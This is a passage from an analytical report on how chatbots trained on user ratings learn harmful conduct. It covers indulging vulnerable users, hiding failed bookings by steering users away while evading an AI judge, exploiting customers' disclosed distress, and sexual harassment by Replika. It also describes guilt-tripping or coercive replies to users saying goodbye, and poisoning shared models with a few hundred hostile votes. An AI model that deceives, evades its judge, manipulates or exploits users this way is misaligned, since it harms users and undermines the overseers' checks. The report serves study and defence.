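Williams and colleagues first tried to prevent the harm by adding public safety data, which records people's judgements about which replies are helpful or safe, to every round of training. Even when this made up as much as 75% of the training data, harmful behaviour in the therapy setting fell only a little. The models scored better on the benchmarks, so a developer who relied on those scores would have underestimated the problem. The safety data probably contained little that resembled a gameable user asking for permission, so a model could learn good behaviour from it and still indulge the users who rewarded it for doing so.

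The second safeguard was a judge, GPT-4o-mini, used to filter out harmful conversations before training. The team tried giving the judge a short instruction, giving it a long list of principles, and having it score harm from 1 to 5, with anything above 2 removed. They also tried using the removed conversations as thumbs-down examples instead of discarding them. These filters often reduced harm, but none worked best in every setting. In the therapy and political settings, the judge removed most of the plainly harmful conversations, but the chatbot learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

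In the booking setting, vetoing stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings but taught it to steer users away from booking at all. In one of the team's examples, it asks whether the user is sure about going to New York in this weather. Users disliked hearing about errors. Suppose they rate an honest admission that the booking failed 3 out of 10, a false confirmation 9, and a change of subject 6. Training on these ratings alone favours the false confirmation. If the judge vetoes false confirmations but allows the change of subject, training favours the change of subject over the honest admission.

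The judge missed many of the evasions, even though it had access to the failed booking and its instructions gave hiding errors from the user as an example of deception. Jiang and colleagues found a similar weakness in newer judges. Their test set was half exploitative replies, so guessing would score 50%. Language models without special training averaged at most 62% accuracy, while classifiers trained for the task reached 79%. The classifiers did worse on kinds of vulnerability missing from their training data.

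The booking result depends partly on how the chatbot was prompted. The researchers told it that users wouldn't know about an error unless it mentioned one, and their simulated error message included an instruction not to suggest booking after an error. This came close to inviting evasion, and different wording might have produced less of it. But the mechanism applies whenever users dislike the honest reply. Removing one kind of dishonest reply then favours another kind that the judge doesn't detect.

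A reward based on several user behaviours might help where a judge fails. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) proposes predicting several behaviours over different periods instead of one positive reaction, so that the developer can count some of them against a reply. For example, if a chatbot falsely confirmed a booking, a complaint from the user the following week could count against that reply. But if the chatbot had talked the user out of the trip, the user would have no false confirmation to complain about.

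### Does it matter that the users were simulated?

No real person rated these chatbots, and the simulation favoured the result. In the overspending conversations, the researchers told the rating model that a gameable user "would like the chatbot to affirm their decision to overspend". This built in a reward for indulgence that was far more consistent than a real person's ratings would be. In the setting about risky actions, users who went ahead had a good experience and could then rate the chatbot higher, which the researchers call unrealistic.

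They respond that the finding holds even if the simulation doesn't represent most users, as long as a small minority sometimes reward harmful replies because they want validation, can't see what the chatbot did, don't foresee the consequences or vote in bad faith. They also argue that repeatedly deploying such chatbots to real people would be expensive and possibly unethical. They cite a study by other researchers in which training on human feedback taught models to mislead the people evaluating them.

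That is a good answer to the claim that gameable users don't exist, and Anthropic's finding that users gave more thumbs up to potentially disempowering conversations makes their existence more plausible still. The answer is weaker on whether real ratings are consistent enough for a chatbot to learn whom to target, because the simulated users rated every reply, whereas most real users seldom rate anything. The volume of ratings could partly make up for this. If 2% of Chai's 700,000 daily star ratings came from gameable users, the chatbot would have 14,000 of their ratings a day to learn from.

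The experiments also provide little evidence about long relationships. The main results come from conversations in which the chatbot wrote one or two replies. When the team trained it on conversations with up to ten replies, training became unstable and didn't produce much more harm. The team expects better training methods to make manipulation over long conversations more effective, but hasn't shown this.

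They also expect separate models for each user to make the problem worse. A shared model must learn to distinguish gameable users from others, while a gameable user's own model is trained only on his ratings. In the earlier arithmetic, his model would get −1 for sound advice and +1 for indulgence, with no ratings from ordinary users to offset his. One person may give too few ratings to change a model much, so the danger would depend on whether the developer also trained it on implicit feedback, such as how long he spent chatting.

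### Later studies

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two models of about 8 billion parameters write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 people with different personalities, and the researchers trained each model on the messages that the majority preferred. They checked both models for five kinds of harmful content, such as false claims about a product, and found increases in nine of the ten cases.

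Some of those increases were small. The 14% rise in misleading sales pitches that the paper highlights was a rise from 23 to 26 per thousand. The largest relative increase was in disinformation in social media posts, which went from 17 to 48 per thousand for one model but fell for the other. The gain in appeal wasn't confined to simulated buyers, since human participants preferred the trained model's sales pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons. But El and Zou's models wrote one message for the whole audience, and a message that pleased only a vulnerable minority would have lost the vote. Their experiment supports the broader claim that training on approval can encourage deception, but it provides little evidence about whether such training leads models to target vulnerable users.

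Jiang and colleagues tested 15 newer models, but gave them a hidden goal instead of training them on ratings. One such goal was to persuade an airline customer to take a $150 voucher when she could have a $420 refund. Fourteen models pushed the goal, and 12 used the customer's distress or money trouble to support it. Among the nine open models, disclosing money trouble raised the rate of exploitation by 10.4 points over the matched control, and disclosing distress raised it by 6.7. Customers who said they had nobody to talk to were no more likely to be exploited than those who had friends and family, and those who said they knew little were slightly less likely to be.

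These models could already use a customer's disclosure against that customer when given a reason to. Feedback training might supply that reason without anyone writing it down, although this study can't show whether it would. GPT-6.1-sol pushed the company's goal in at most 2.1% of replies, which shows that a model can resist such an instruction, but not that it would resist training. The safety-trained Llama model had also discouraged drug use before Williams and colleagues trained it on ratings.

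Nie and colleagues found that the ratio of positive to negative signals in Meta's production data differed greatly between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation. Their reward models learned to recognise the type of conversation instead of judging the reply, and relied too much on how satisfied the user had seemed in earlier messages. Neither error is targeting by itself, because adding the same amount to the score of every possible reply in a conversation doesn't change which reply scores highest. Targeting would also require the reward model to prefer a different kind of reply for vulnerable users than for everyone else. Meta could check for this by scoring the same pair of replies, one sound and one indulgent, after two conversations that differ only in what the user has disclosed.

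## Hostile and coordinated feedback

Hostile feedback is input or ratings that someone gives in order to change how a chatbot treats other people, against those people's wishes or interests. The last condition excludes users who want to change how the chatbot treats others for their benefit, such as someone who reports a slur so that nobody else has to read it. Hostile feedback also differs from that of a gameable user who gives a thumbs up to bad advice, because he sincerely approves of the advice and is usually the person it harms.

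One person with a grudge can cast many hostile votes without coordinating with anyone. Coordinated feedback may be honest rather than hostile, for example when members of a forum agree to downvote an update because they dislike how cold it made their companions.

### Sincere votes with the same effect

Suppose 30,000 users of a companion app like sexual role-play and upvote it, while most people who dislike it leave without voting. After training on these ratings, the shared model propositions a new user who only wanted to practise her Spanish. Vice gave roughly this explanation for Replika's behaviour. The 30,000 users voted honestly, and none of them wanted to bother the new user.

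The 30,000 could instead have been trolls who found it funny to have the chatbot proposition strangers. The vote log could be identical, and training would then produce the same model, but the developer would need a different fix. The developer can discard trolls' votes without losing anything. Discarding enthusiasts' votes would lose accurate information about what to offer them, so the developer should keep those votes but apply them only to people who have asked for sexual role-play.

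### What happened to Tay

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that talked like a 19-year-old American, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. A few hours later, according to IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft’s Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019), a post on the message board 4chan linked to the account and urged people to flood it with bigoted language. Microsoft suspended Tay about 16 hours after its release. By then it had posted more than 95,000 tweets, including many racist and misogynistic ones.

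Microsoft's first explanations of Tay's behaviour don't quite match. MIT Technology Review's *Why Microsoft Accidentally Unleashed a Neo-Nazi Sexbot* (2016) quotes a statement blaming a "coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills". In an email quoted in The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016), the company wrote instead that some of Tay's responses were inappropriate "as it learns", and that they reflected the conversations some people were having with it. On 25 March Microsoft apologised and again blamed a coordinated attack, which it said had exploited a vulnerability. Microsoft did not explain how Tay learned in any of these statements.

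Anyone could tell Tay "repeat after me" and it would post their words as its own. According to IEEE Spectrum, Microsoft had built this function in. The Verge searched through the tweets and found that many of the nastiest had come about this way, which required no learning.

Tay also produced offensive remarks that nobody had dictated. When a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay answered that he had learned totalitarianism from Hitler, "the inventor of atheism". MIT Technology Review's reporter teased Tay about pop music and got a remark about rape. IEEE Spectrum treats the Gervais reply as something Tay picked up from the trolls, but it could also have come from the public data Microsoft trained Tay on before the launch. The timing doesn't settle the question, because Tay's tweets would have turned ugly once the trolls arrived whether it was learning from them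 or just repeating them. Within 15 hours Tay called feminism a "cancer" and also said it loved feminism, which looks more like repeating different people than a lasting change of persona. Quartz's *Microsoft’s AI millennial chatbot became a racist jerk* said it was unclear how much Tay had learned. Microsoft could have found out by asking a copy of Tay from before the launch the same questions.

Tay is good evidence that people will organise to corrupt a chatbot, but it provides little evidence about whether they could do so through ratings, because its users weren't rating anything. So far as Tay learned from users, it apparently imitated what they wrote, so a troll could supply the exact words. When a developer trains on ratings, the chatbot writes the replies and users can only make some kinds of reply more likely. Tay also posted in public, so a line that one person dictated reached everyone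 without any change to the model, whereas private conversations on a companion app don't spread that way.

### Helpers and trolls at Meta

In August 2022 Meta tried a more cautious way of learning from the public, collecting the data first and training a new model later. It put BlenderBot 3 on a website open to adults in the United States, where users could give each message a thumbs up or down and choose a reason for a thumbs down. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes a model with 175 billion parameters, internet access and long-term memory, and a plan to keep improving it using conversations from the site. The models are now several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest, but Meta released much of the data and reported in unusual detail how it tried to find trolls.

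Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, tested ways of telling helpful users from trolls. They trained a classifier to recognise unsafe messages, using about 200 labelled messages from simulated users who each supplied about ten. Helpers labelled everything correctly. Ordinary trolls gave the wrong label 80% of the time. "Gaslight trolls" wrote only subtly worded unsafe messages and marked them all safe.

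To find bad labels, the team split the data into parts, trained a classifier on all but one part, and used it to predict the labels in the remaining part. They treated a label as suspect if it differed from the prediction. They could remove individual suspect messages, remove every message from a user with too many suspect labels, or do both. The table shows the final classifier's error rate on clean data.

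| What the team removed | Helpers only | Half ordinary trolls | Half gaslight trolls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4% | 31% | 21% |
| Suspect messages | 5% | 19% | 31% |
| Suspect users | 6% | 23% | 38% |
| Suspect users, then other suspect messages | 5% | 12% | 28% |
| Exactly the troll data | 4% | 8% | 5% |

Against ordinary trolls, removing users entirely worked less well than removing single messages, because it also discarded correct labels from users who trolled only some of the time. Combining the two methods worked best and caught 83% of the troll examples, but 46% of the examples it removed were sound.

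None of the methods did better than doing nothing against gaslight trolls, and all three in the table made the classifier worse. Ju and colleagues suggest this happened partly because the data contained no correctly labelled examples of such messages to check the trolls against. A campaign on a companion app might create the same problem if it focused on a subject that few other users raised.

The team also judged messages from real BlenderBot 3 users, and again did better by considering each user's other messages. In that test, though, they were looking for bad messages, not dishonest votes. Ju and colleagues expected trolls to behave differently in different places, citing the contrast between Tay and XiaoIce, Microsoft's companion chatbot in China.

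Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, then used the public's votes to train a successor. They classed a conversation as adversarial if a safety classifier flagged more than 5% of its messages, which was true of about a quarter of the 227,637 conversations they analysed. Many people who were abusive to the chatbot nevertheless seem to have voted honestly. In adversarial conversations, crowdworkers approved of 81% of the replies that users had liked and 77% of those that users hadn't rated, compared with 92% and 85% in other conversations. Likes from adversarial conversations were therefore less informative, but discarding the votes of everyone who swore at the chatbot would remove many honest ones.

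Removing suspect voters helped only a little. A reward model trained on users' votes agreed with crowdworkers 80.7% of the time. Filtering out users whose votes disagreed too often with a model's predictions raised agreement to 82.0%. Training on labels from paid crowdworkers raised it to 88.8%, with about a quarter as many labels. That comparison favours the crowdworkers, because they also labelled the test data, but it suggests that the trolls this filter could find weren't the main problem with the votes. Some of the remaining mismatch was probably honest disagreement, since crowdworkers approved of more than half of the replies that users had marked nonsensical.

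Xu and colleagues also compared training on votes with imitating users, which is closer to what Tay seems to have done. Training a smaller BlenderBot to imitate everything that users had written lowered the share of its replies that a reward model rated good from 83% to 79%. Training directly on users' votes raised the share to 85%. Using the votes to train a reward model, which then labeled all the chatbot's past replies, raised it to 89.5%. These scores are automatic, and a test of chatbot replies may be unfair to a model that has learned to write like a user. Still, training on the votes helped mildly even though some of the users were trolls, whereas imitating the same users made the chatbot worse.

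### Can a few hundred votes change a shared model?

Meta's trolls mostly acted alone and without a plan. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested what one determined user could do to a shared model with only messages and votes. They mixed simulated feedback from that user with ordinary feedback and used it to fine-tune open models with about 7 billion parameters.

When choosing between a true and a false statement about an invented animal, the model originally chose the false one 5% of the time. After training on 2,000 examples, 200 of them hostile, it chose the false one 51% or 65% of the time, depending on the form of the attack. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to 81%. Scores on a general knowledge test barely changed, so a developer who checked only those scores would have missed these increases.

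The attack was much weaker when the model answered in its own words. When asked open-ended questions about the invented animal or the financial news, it gave the same answers as before training, even with 2,000 hostile examples. With 5,000 hostile examples out of 10,000, false claims appeared in 16% of its answers. But 200 hostile examples were enough to make it write insecure code in 60% of programming tasks.

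Hillel and colleagues suggest that making a model favour something it already does is easier than replacing something it knows. If so, a chatbot's persona may be easier to attack than its factual knowledge, because a model can already write flattery, insults and sexual remarks. They didn't test this, and changing a chatbot's general manner might take many more votes than changing one coding habit.

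The share of hostile feedback mattered less than the amount. Even 100 hostile examples among 10,000 ordinary ones left the model choosing the false financial news 73% of the time. The researchers think this is because ordinary feedback mostly concerns other subjects and so doesn't counteract the hostile examples. At Chai, 200 hostile votes would be only 0.03% of a day's 700,000 star ratings. But if all 200 concerned replies to bereaved users, and only 300 other ratings did, the hostile votes would make up 40% of the feedback on that subject. This example is hypothetical and goes beyond the study's result, since the most diluted attack tested had one hostile example in a hundred.

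The experiments used small models, and Hillel and colleagues couldn't test the safeguards that commercial services may have. Most of their results come from KTO, the method that Williams and colleagues used to train on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Hillel and colleagues call the effect of DPO comparable, but the figures they give are far lower, at about 11% for forced choices and 5% for open answers. Aggregating votes is clearly not a sufficient defence, but it is still unknown whether a few hundred votes would get through a large company's data checks and change its chatbot.

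### Weighting users by trust

A developer can give each user $i$ a weight $w_i$ and replace the average rating with

$$\bar r = \frac{\sum_i w_i r_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

where $r_i$ is that user's average rating of a certain kind of reply. Removing a user means setting the weight to zero.

Suppose 900 regular users each downvote an insult once, and 300 raiders each upvote it five times. Counting an upvote as +1 and a downvote as −1, the average over all votes is +0.25, so training favours the insult. Giving each account equal weight changes the average to −0.5. If the developer can also recognise the raiders and cut their weight to a tenth, the average falls to −0.94.

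Trolls are hard to recognise. Both Meta teams distrusted users who disagreed with a model trained on other users' labels. When every simulated user was a helper, methods of this kind raised the error rate from 4% to as much as 6%, because they mistook some helpers for trolls. That increase is small, but those helpers all shared one standard of what was unsafe, whereas users of a companion app don't agree on what makes a good friend. A grieving user who can't bear cheerful replies may disagree with the model as often as a troll does, and a filter based on disagreement would discard feedback from both.

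Such a filter can also amplify a sincere majority's preference. Suppose none of the voters are trolls, and 60% upvote flirtatious replies while 40% downvote them, for an average of +0.2. Ordinary replies average 0. If the reference model flirts in 10% of replies and β is 0.5, the report's usual KL formula gives 14% after training. If the developer then removes the 40% who objected, on the grounds that they disagree with the predicted rating, the average rises to +1 and the trained model flirts in 45% of replies.

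The developer could base trust on something other than agreement with the majority. Trusting older accounts more would slow down a raid by new accounts, but it would also give more influence to long-standing users, who may already supply most of the data. Trusting users who agree with paid annotators would prevent the majority from defining honesty, but the annotators' taste would define it instead. That seems fair enough for deciding whether a message contains a slur, but much less fair for deciding whether a companion should be blunt or affectionate. Ju and colleagues mention that engaged users could police trolls, as Wikipedia's editors do, but on a companion app they would have to read other people's private conversations.

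None of these ways of assigning trust would reliably protect the woman who wanted to practise her Spanish. The people who upvoted sexual role-play may have old accounts and a long record of honest votes. Her account is new, and if she downvotes the proposition, a filter based on disagreement may count that against her.

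## Sexual harassment and other failures in companion apps

In January 2023, Replika had dozens of one-star reviews in the App Store from people who had wanted a friend or somebody to talk to, but the chatbot kept making sexual advances. Vice reported that users had been complaining about this for almost two years. One reviewer who claimed to be a minor wrote that the chatbot wanted to touch them in "private areas". Vice's reporter also tried the app for about a month. On the free "friend" setting, the chatbot flirted aggressively and asked several times for romantic role-play. After the reporter paid for a subscription and chose the girlfriend setting, it started sending lewd pictures unprompted.

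### What the reviews contain

For *AI-induced Sexual Harassment* (2025), Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi collected 154,315 English-language reviews of Replika from the US Google Play Store, written between September 2017 and October 2023. They removed very short reviews and those longer than 68 tokens (roughly 50 words), then used software to select the negative ones, which left 35,105 reviews.

The team defined online sexual harassment as unwanted sexual behaviour on a digital platform that makes a person feel offended, humiliated or intimidated. Two annotators applied this definition to 500 reviews and agreed almost perfectly. GPT-3.5's labels matched theirs fairly well, and it was much cheaper than GPT-4, so the team used it to label the whole set. It flagged 1,040 reviews. The annotators read all of these, removed 240 that weren't about harassment, and assigned each of the other 800 one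 or more themes.

| What the reviewer described | Reviews | Share of the 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Advances that continued after the user objected | 177 | 22.1% |
| Unwanted sexual pictures, or requests for the user's own photos | 106 | 13.2% |
| Flirtation used to sell a subscription | 93 | 11.6% |
| Downvotes, stop commands or relationship settings that didn't work | 85 | 10.6% |
| Advances very early on | 79 | 9.9% |
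| Disturbing role-play | 23 | 2.9% |
| Harassment, with too little detail to classify | 317 | 39.6% |

One reviewer had chosen the "brother" setting to avoid advances but got them anyway. Another's Replika sent her "romantic selfies" while she was upset about her boyfriend. In 21 of the reviews, the writers identified themselves as minors, including one still in elementary school.

The 800 reviews are 0.5% of those the team collected. If each came from a different person, they represent 8 in every 100,000 of Replika's 10 million registered users. Neither number measures how common harassment was, because most users never write a review and people with a grievance may be more likely to write one. Of the 800 complaints, 22% described a persistent disregard for the user's boundaries. Drexel University's press release about the study, *What Happens When a Companion Chatbot Crosses the Line?*,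 wrongly reports this as 22% of users.

The study also missed some cases. Apart from the 500-review sample, nobody checked the roughly 34,000 reviews that GPT-3.5 hadn't flagged. If 1% of those described harassment, they would add about 340 cases and bring the total to over 1,100. The length limit excluded the most detailed accounts, and the sentiment filter could have dropped a positive review that mentioned unwanted flirting. On the other hand, the researchers couldn't check any review against the conversation behind it. One reviewer was convinced that Replika's staff in India were watching users through their cameras, apparently because the chatbot had claimed to be a member of that staff.

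A company with the chat logs could measure the share of conversations in which the chatbot makes a sexual advance that the user hasn't invited, and how often it makes another after the user objects. The reviews suggest that persistent advances were a serious problem for some users, but they don't include the total number of conversations or objections needed to calculate these rates.

### Five possible causes

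Afsaneh Razi, one of the study's authors, said in the press release that the harassment was probably happening because companies train on their users' data without screening out harmful interactions. That may be right, but reviews don't contain information about training. Users, journalists and researchers have suggested at least five explanations, each of which leads to different predictions. In the table, "pooled learning" means training one shared model on many users' conversations.

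| Possible cause | What it predicts | What the company could check |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled learning from users who wanted erotic talk | Advances increase after retraining on chat logs, even in new accounts | Whether the increase disappears when it retrains without the erotic conversations |
| Upvotes | Sexual replies earn more upvotes than other replies in similar conversations | Whether the increase disappears when it retrains with the votes shuffled |
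| The base model's training data | Advances occur before any training on users | How the original model behaves in the same test conversations |
| Scripted romance | Many users receive the same words at the same point | Whether repeated messages match the script library |
| The sale of romantic features | Advances cluster around subscription offers | Whether advances fall among free users who, at random, get no offers |

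Pooled learning can draw on a large amount of erotic material. Tong (2023), in *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?*, reports that the maker of another chatbot, Kuki, said a quarter of the more than one billion messages sent to it were sexual or romantic, even though the company designed Kuki to deflect such messages. Some Replika users also complained that the chatbot made advances within minutes of their starting to use it. A change in the shared model could explain this, because a new account has no history to learn from, but scripts or the base model would explain it equally well. The evidence also has a gap, because the training Fedorenko described used GPT-3's replies, not users' messages.

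Luka trained on upvotes, and Namvarpour and colleagues cite research that Replika's main users are young men, who are more inclined than others to start offensive conversations with chatbots. If these users also upvote sexual replies, their votes could change the replies everyone else receives. But Luka hasn't published how often users upvote sexual replies. The timing also gives this explanation little support. Kuyda said that by August 2021 Replika was using a model fine-tuned on user feedback, and complaints peaked more than a year later. Complaints also date back to 2017, when votes could retrain little of the app.

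The base model could have learned the behaviour before Replika's users had any influence on it. According to Live Science's *Replika AI chatbot is sexually harassing users, including minors, new study claims*, the company's website described training on more than 100 million dialogues from across the web, with crowdsourcing and classifiers to remove harmful material. People flirt with and pester each other in such dialogues. This explanation fits some complaints particularly well, such as those about Replikas telling users that they were 25 years old, that they were watching through the camera, or that they had recorded a video. Humans can truthfully write such things to each other, and it's hard to imagine many Replika users upvoting the claims about cameras. There is no count of how often the model made unwanted advances before Luka trained it on feedback.

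Replika was mostly hand-scripted at first, as Kuyda recalled in PC Gamer's *A chatbot with roots in a dead artist's memorial*, so scripts could account for some of the oldest complaints. They could also explain some of the more recent ones. One reviewer's chatbot said it "missed" the reviewer and offered blurred lingerie pictures by the seventh message of their first conversation. Vice reported that a user had discovered that Replika's "spicy selfies" came from a database of illustrations, sorted by pose and skin colour. A language model may have written the message, but people designed the feature that attached the picture, blurred it and asked for money.

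Luka had a financial reason to design such a feature. Tong reports that about 250,000 of Replika's 2 million users paid for a subscription, which cost $69.99 a year and let them make the chatbot a romantic partner. Artem Rodichev, the company's former head of AI, told her that sexual role-play was part of the business model and that Replika emphasised it after realising it could increase subscriptions. Kuyda disputed that the company had lured users with promises of sex, though she acknowledged a brief advertising campaign for "NSFW" pictures. She gave a different history in The Decoder's *Replika reveals a fundamental chatbot dilemma by censoring erotic chats*, saying that the shift towards romance began around 2018 and that the company considered limiting it but kept it because users said it helped with loneliness. If so, user feedback shaped the persona through a management decision, and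 may also have shaped it through training.

The best evidence for scripts and sales as causes is the timing of the complaints. According to Namvarpour and colleagues, complaints surged around September 2022, when Replikas began sending selfies. They peaked at 2.97% of the month's reviews in December, when the company extended erotic selfies to male avatars. (The paper dates the peak to December 2023, but its data end in October of that year, so the correct year must be 2022.) Press coverage came after the peak, so it can't explain it. Complaints fell when Luka restricted erotic role-play in February 2023, but that doesn't favour any one cause, because a filter removes sexual replies whatever their source.

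The selfies and sales pitches together are the most likely explanation for the peak in late 2022. Between 22% and 41% of the 483 reviews with enough detail to classify mentioned one or the other. They explain less well why Replikas continued after users said no, or why users who had already paid also complained. One paying user had bought the romantic partner setting and complained that her Replika assaulted her in role-play. The base model, pooled learning and upvotes are more likely explanations for this kind of behaviour, but no public evidence shows which of them mattered most.

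The causes may also have worked together. In an invented test, Luka switches subscription offers and vote training on and off separately and counts unwanted advances per 1,000 conversations:

| | No subscription offers | Subscription offers |
|---|---|---|
| Model not trained on votes | 5 | 20 |
| Model trained on votes | 15 | 60 |

Here the sales offers introduce the topic of sex, and the model trained on votes is more likely to continue with it. Of the 60 advances, removing the offers would prevent 45 and removing the vote training would prevent 40. These add up to more than 60 because many of the advances need both causes, so it is right to blame either one.

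### Why a downvote is not a refusal

Some reviewers had repeatedly downvoted their Replika's advances without effect. They seem to have thought that downvoting was a way of saying no. Although a vote works very differently from a refusal, Replika encouraged this belief by telling users that their reactions help the chatbot learn.

A user can downvote a sexual advance only after reading it, so the vote can't prevent that advance. It is also only one vote among many. If sexual replies have received 70 upvotes and 30 downvotes, counted as +1 and −1, their average is 0.40, and one more downvote lowers it to 0.39. The developer may not use the vote until the next round of training, or may ignore downvotes, as Luka did when it fine-tuned only on upvoted replies. Meanwhile, there may be nothing to stop the chatbot from making another advance in its next message.

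Even an app that uses downvotes immediately may not treat them as refusals. Suppose it chooses the reply $y$ with the highest value of

$$r(x,y) - \lambda\,d(x,y)$$

where $r$ is the reply's predicted rating in context $x$, $d$ is the predicted chance of a downvote, and $\lambda$ is how much the developer cares about downvotes. A sexual reply has a rating of 3 and a 40% chance of a downvote, while an ordinary reply has a rating of 1 and a 5% chance. With $\lambda = 2$, the sexual reply wins by 2.2 to 0.9. The developer would have to raise $\lambda$ above 5.7 to change the result, and a sexual reply with a higher rating could still win.

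When a user gives a stop command, the app should remove sexual replies from the candidates and choose the best of the rest, regardless of how high the removed replies would have scored or how other users have voted. The command should take effect from the next message, apply only to that user, and stay in force until the user lifts it.

For that to work, the app itself has to recognise and enforce the command. If "stop" only enters the language model's context, the model may not act on it. Namvarpour and colleagues found reviewers who had typed "no" and "stop" repeatedly while the advances continued. A company could also make the downvote button act as a stop command, for example by blocking sexual messages as soon as a user marks one as offensive. The developer could still pool downvotes to find problems that affect many people.

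An upvote isn't consent, either. The Drexel researchers borrow a definition from feminist writers in which consent must be voluntary, informed, specific, reversible and unburdensome. Someone who upvotes a flirtatious joke hasn't specifically agreed to receive explicit pictures, and other users can't consent for her by upvoting. Kent, the user who had tried to teach his Replika by objecting, wanted something closer to this definition. He told Vice that people should opt in to sexual conversations instead of finding it nearly impossible to opt out.

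### Guilt and pleading at the end of a conversation

Companion chatbots can also ignore a user's wish to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) began by measuring how often people say goodbye to chatbots. Users said goodbye in 11.5% of conversations on Flourish, a companion app for wellbeing, and 23% on Cleverbot, an older chatbot. Farewells were more common in longer conversations.

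They then tested how six companion apps respond to goodbyes. GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges and then sent a goodbye from a prepared list, such as "I think I'll log off now." The team collected 200 replies from each app, and two researchers classified them by hand. The paper's abstract calls the goodbyes "real farewells", although they came from a simulated user.

The share of manipulative replies was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai, an average of 37.4% across the five apps. Flourish produced none. The category is broad and includes both "You're leaving already?" and a reply in which the chatbot grabs the user's arm and tells her she isn't going. About 50 of the 1,000 replies from the first five apps used that kind of physical or coercive language.

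To test whether the tactics work, the team had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with a GPT-4 companion called Jessie and then send a goodbye. Each person received one of six replies at random, then could leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange that included one of these kinds of reply and rated how likely they were to stop using the app.

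| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Further messages | Further seconds | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | – | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| The user is leaving too soon | 34% | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| The chatbot needs the user | 21% | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |
| The user owes it an answer | 20% | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| The user will miss something | 16% | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
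| The user may not go | 13% | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |

The researchers didn't test a sixth tactic, ignoring the goodbye, which appeared in 3% of the manipulative replies.

Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) reports that these tactics increased engagement up to 14-fold. The baseline was only about a quarter of a message per person, however, and even the most successful reply kept people for only about 80 seconds longer than the neutral one. In that reply, the chatbot said it wanted to tell the user one more thing before they left, so many people asked what it was. In another experiment with 1,160 people, the tactic worked as well after a five-minute conversation as after a 15-minute one.

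In the team's analysis, curiosity and anger helped explain the extra messages, while enjoyment and guilt did not. The role of anger supports Pang and colleagues' suspicion that a chatbot can get another message by provoking the user. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had replied to a manipulative message. In three quarters of them, the person repeated that they wanted to leave, and in 43% they were polite about it. A developer who measures success by the number of messages would count these repeated attempts to leave as successes.

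### Where the clinging comes from

De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the apps' replies come from optimisation, developers' instructions or side effects of fine-tuning. De Freitas told the Harvard Gazette that a company which earns money from engagement is tempted to use the moment when a user says goodbye. That income gives companies a motive, but it doesn't show that any of them trained their chatbots to discourage users from leaving.

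Training for longer sessions could produce this behaviour. Chai's 2023 reward model favoured replies that kept the user writing, and a reply that delayed a departing user would often qualify. Yet Chai had the lowest rate of manipulation of the five apps that manipulated users, and the two tactics that appeared most often in the apps produced the fewest extra messages in the experiment. These findings are only weak evidence against this explanation, because Chai has since changed how it collects feedback, and the experiment tested a single example of each tactic on people who had just met the chatbot.

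The clinging may also come from how the personas were written. Vice's *'He Would Still Be Here'* (2023) lists "possessive girlfriend" among the characters on Chai, and such a character would cling because its author wrote it that way. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers chose popular characters at random, so some of the replies may just have been in character. Flourish, which was designed as a wellness companion, never clung. The explanation fits Replika less obviously because it offers a single companion, though its staff could have written neediness into that persona too. Comparing characters that run on the same model would test this, but the study reports its results by app.

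A chatbot might also try to keep users from leaving because it imitates how people talk. De Freitas remarked that a person might say goodbye ten times before leaving. A friend might ordinarily say "You're leaving already?", which is an example of the most common type of manipulative reply in the apps. People in online role-play conventionally describe actions, such as grabbing someone's arm, between asterisks. Imitation alone doesn't explain why Talkie's rate of manipulative replies was four times Chai's, unless the apps' models learned from very different text.

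Persona writing and imitation together fit the present pattern better than optimisation does, but optimisation could still change it. In *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026), De Freitas calls the tactics that people don't notice particularly pernicious. Hinting that the user will miss something kept people longest without making them more inclined to quit the app, whereas pleading made them much more inclined to quit. A company that ran A/B tests on both session length and retention would therefore tend to keep the hints and drop the pleading, even if nobody there had set out to manipulate users. It could check for this by sending the same 200 goodbyes to each new version of the chatbot and seeing whether hints became more common.

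### A death in Belgium

In 2023 a Belgian man in his thirties, whom the press called Pierre, died by suicide after talking for six weeks with a chatbot called Eliza on the Chai app. La Libre's *Without these conversations with the chatbot Eliza* (2023) first reported the story, using an interview with his widow and chat logs she provided. He had become extremely anxious about climate change and withdrawn from family and friends. The Brussels Times' *Belgian man dies by suicide following exchanges with ChatGPT* (2023), whose headline misidentifies the chatbot, dates the first signs of trouble to about two years earlier.

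According to Vice, Eliza professed love and jealousy and told Pierre that his wife and children were dead. The Markup's *In AI We Don't Trust* (2023) reports that Eliza encouraged him when he expressed suicidal thoughts. His widow believes that he would still be alive without those conversations.

Chai told La Libre that it was working on the chatbot and that users who expressed suicidal thoughts would now see a message urging them to seek help. When Vice tested the app after the change, the chatbot still gave harmful information about suicide on request. Chai's co-founder Thomas Rianlan said it would be wrong to blame GPT-J, Chai's base model, and that Chai itself had made the model "more emotional, fun and engaging".

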